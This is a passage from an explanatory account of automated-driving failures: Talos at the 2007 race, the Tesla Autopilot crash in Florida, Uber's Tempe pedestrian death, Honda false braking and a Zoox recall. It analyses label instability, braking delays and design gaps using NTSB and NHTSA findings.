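In a test drive before the race, sensor noise also made the software in MIT's Talos briefly lose track of a vehicle at an intersection. When the software detected the vehicle again, it assigned it a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival. Talos then went first, although it was the other vehicle's turn. MIT's engineers responded by dropping the vehicle category and relying on the distinction between static and moving objects.

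This solved one problem but contributed to another, because a parked car and a car about to pull out are both static, although people treat them differently. Earlier in the race, Skynet had stopped in the wrong lane, and a human driver who had to get past it drove up onto the kerb instead of crossing in front of it.

Some other teams recorded whether each stationary object had ever moved. This would have helped with a queuing car, but not with one that had been still since it first came into view. Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings after the race. It recognised Skynet and the car following it in only a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles among the trees. Simply adding a detector of that quality to Talos would have reintroduced unstable labels.

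### A truck across the road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, was on. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's logs contained no sign that it had detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake.

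Tesla had designed the warning and emergency braking system to recognise vehicles that were slow, stopped or slowing down ahead of the car in the same lane. It had not designed the system to recognise a truck from the side. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera could not identify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected the object.

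Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each sensor detects 90% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent, the car would brake in only 0.01% of empty scenes but respond to just 81% of real obstacles. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent. The Tesla's logs recorded no detection of the trailer, so investigators can't tell from them whether the camera, the radar or both missed it. Investigators recovered some camera images from the car, but none of the crash.

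Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking. None said that their systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing or turning left in front of them. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla because the system had performed as designed.

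A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail to protect people, as the airbag did in the German court case. In the SOTIF standard's terms, the missing requirement to handle crossing traffic was an insufficiency of specification, and the turning truck was the triggering condition. We can't tell whether the same camera software would have recognised the trailer if Tesla had required it to.

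NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation, and did not name perception as the probable cause. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to about ten seconds. NTSB also criticised the design of Autopilot, which allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

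According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps and does not normally cross. The software did not enforce this operational design domain, so drivers could use automatic steering elsewhere, including on the road where the crash happened. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have kept it off at that intersection without any improvement in perception.

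### Changing labels in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, at 39 miles per hour. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never classified her as a pedestrian. The first label in the table came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

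| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Not moving after each switch, or along the left lane while the label lasts |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
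| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The changing labels did so much harm because the system discarded an object's past positions when its label changed. It predicted movement from those positions and a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. An object newly labelled "other" had neither past positions nor a goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was.

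The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded the record of her movement each time it relabeled her. When it kept a label long enough to calculate a path, it assumed a goal that would take her along the left lane. In neither case did it predict that she would move in front of the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer carry out that maneuver.

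A correct label might not have been enough. Uber's software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only from their observed speed and direction, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not treat people crossing outside a crosswalk as an expected case.

Uber had good reason to expect this case. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, its human operators reported that they sometimes met people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and their training prepared them for it. Uber required the operators to handle such pedestrians but had not written that requirement into the software.

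### Too late to brake

Uber's system also delayed emergency braking by one second. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden, extreme manoeuvres. If the danger was still there after the second but full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually.

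At about 45 miles per hour, a car that kept to those two limits would need roughly 42 metres to stop. The software first labelled the woman a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when only about 22 metres were left.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little at that point. If the car had begun braking immediately but kept to the same limits, it would have hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39, mainly because it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles per hour. These rough calculations ignore the slight slowing that had already begun, but they suggest that most of the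 chance to save her was lost earlier, while the software was relabelling her.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 slight variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results support keeping a second braking system, but they don't show that Volvo's perception would have recognised the pedestrian, because Volvo assumed in the simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

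As in Florida, the NTSB placed the main responsibility on people. It determined that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, which had left the company without good procedures for assessing risk or supervising operators.

### What kind of classifier was it?

Uber's unstable labels resemble those of the neural network that Burton and colleagues imagined, and they fit the Bosch engineers' description of brittleness. But neither of NTSB's published accounts identifies the algorithm that produced them. The accident report mentions machine learning only in a general remark about the development of automated driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a separate factual account of Uber's system, covers the sensors, the timeline and the braking limits. It states that the software combined data from lidar,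 radar and cameras to classify objects, but does not explain how it did so.

The published record is unclear about why the software never chose the label "pedestrian". In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the woman's position away from a crossing, which suggests that location affected the label. In its analysis, however, the NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not expect them to cross the road away from a crossing. The two accounts call for different repairs, because under the first, an assumption about where people walk may have caused the wrong labels, while under the second, the classifier failed for some other reason.

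The causes that arose after classification are much clearer. The software discarded objects' past positions, assigned goals by class, did not account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and delayed emergency braking. The NTSB describes all of these as design features, and each could have caused the same harm with a hand-written classifier.

The incident with the earlier version of Talos shows that this can happen in practice. Its software lost track of a vehicle and gave it a new identity when it reappeared, which erased the vehicle's place in the queue. Uber's software in Tempe erased a pedestrian's movement history whenever her label changed. Both systems tied an object's history to an identity that could change while the object stayed the same. Sensor noise made the identity unstable in the Talos incident, but the cause in Tempe is unknown and may have been different.

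The remedy did not depend on the type of classifier either. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions even when its label changed. Some teams in 2007 had similarly recorded whether a stationary object had ever moved. A detector that alternates between "vehicle" and "bicycle" is much less dangerous if the tracking software has recorded that the object has been moving towards the car's lane for three seconds.

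Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The new version also included many changes, so the result does not show whether better labels or better tracking caused the improvement.

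### Braking for nothing

Talos's speed threshold, the Tesla's two-sensor requirement and Uber's one-second delay all made the vehicle less likely to react to something that wasn't there. MIT and Uber chose their rules for that reason, and Tesla probably did too. All three rules also made the vehicle more likely to ignore a real hazard. The bus warning system at Carnegie Mellon was instead prone to false alarms, but it could not apply the brakes.

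In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into emergency braking in about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, production cars that use a radar and a camera to detect obstacles. The agency had received 278 complaints of cars braking with nothing in the way, including six allegations of a collision with minor injuries. The danger is the same as in the 2012 drinks-can example. NHTSA widened the investigation in 2024 to about 3 million vehicles.

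The original figures amount to roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but the true failure rate could be higher or lower. Many drivers who experience false braking never report it, and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard. It is also impossible to tell from the complaints whether a poor radar reflection, a threshold or a trained classifier was responsible. Still, the complaints show that needless braking, which engineers raise thresholds to avoid, is a real problem.

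### A wrong prediction in 2025

In May 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. A car had approached an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side and then stopped. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would keep going and could not avoid a collision. Zoox described the fault as an inaccurate prediction of another vehicle's movement and corrected it with a software update.

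In 2007, Talos had made the opposite mistake by assuming that a nearly stationary vehicle would stay put. Detecting the other vehicle was not enough in either case, because its next move depended on its driver or planning software. Fletcher and colleagues had already suggested that vehicles could transmit their planned movements to each other by radio, but acknowledged that this would be much less useful while many cars lacked the equipment.

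The Zoox recall gives a more specific cause than a count of complaints does, but it doesn't show which type of algorithm was involved. A trained model could have learned that approaching cars usually continue, or an engineer could have written that assumption into the software. To tell which, investigators would need to know how the software made the prediction and, if it used a trained model, which examples the model had learned from. They would also need to run the same recording through a different predictor to see whether the error was specific to that design.
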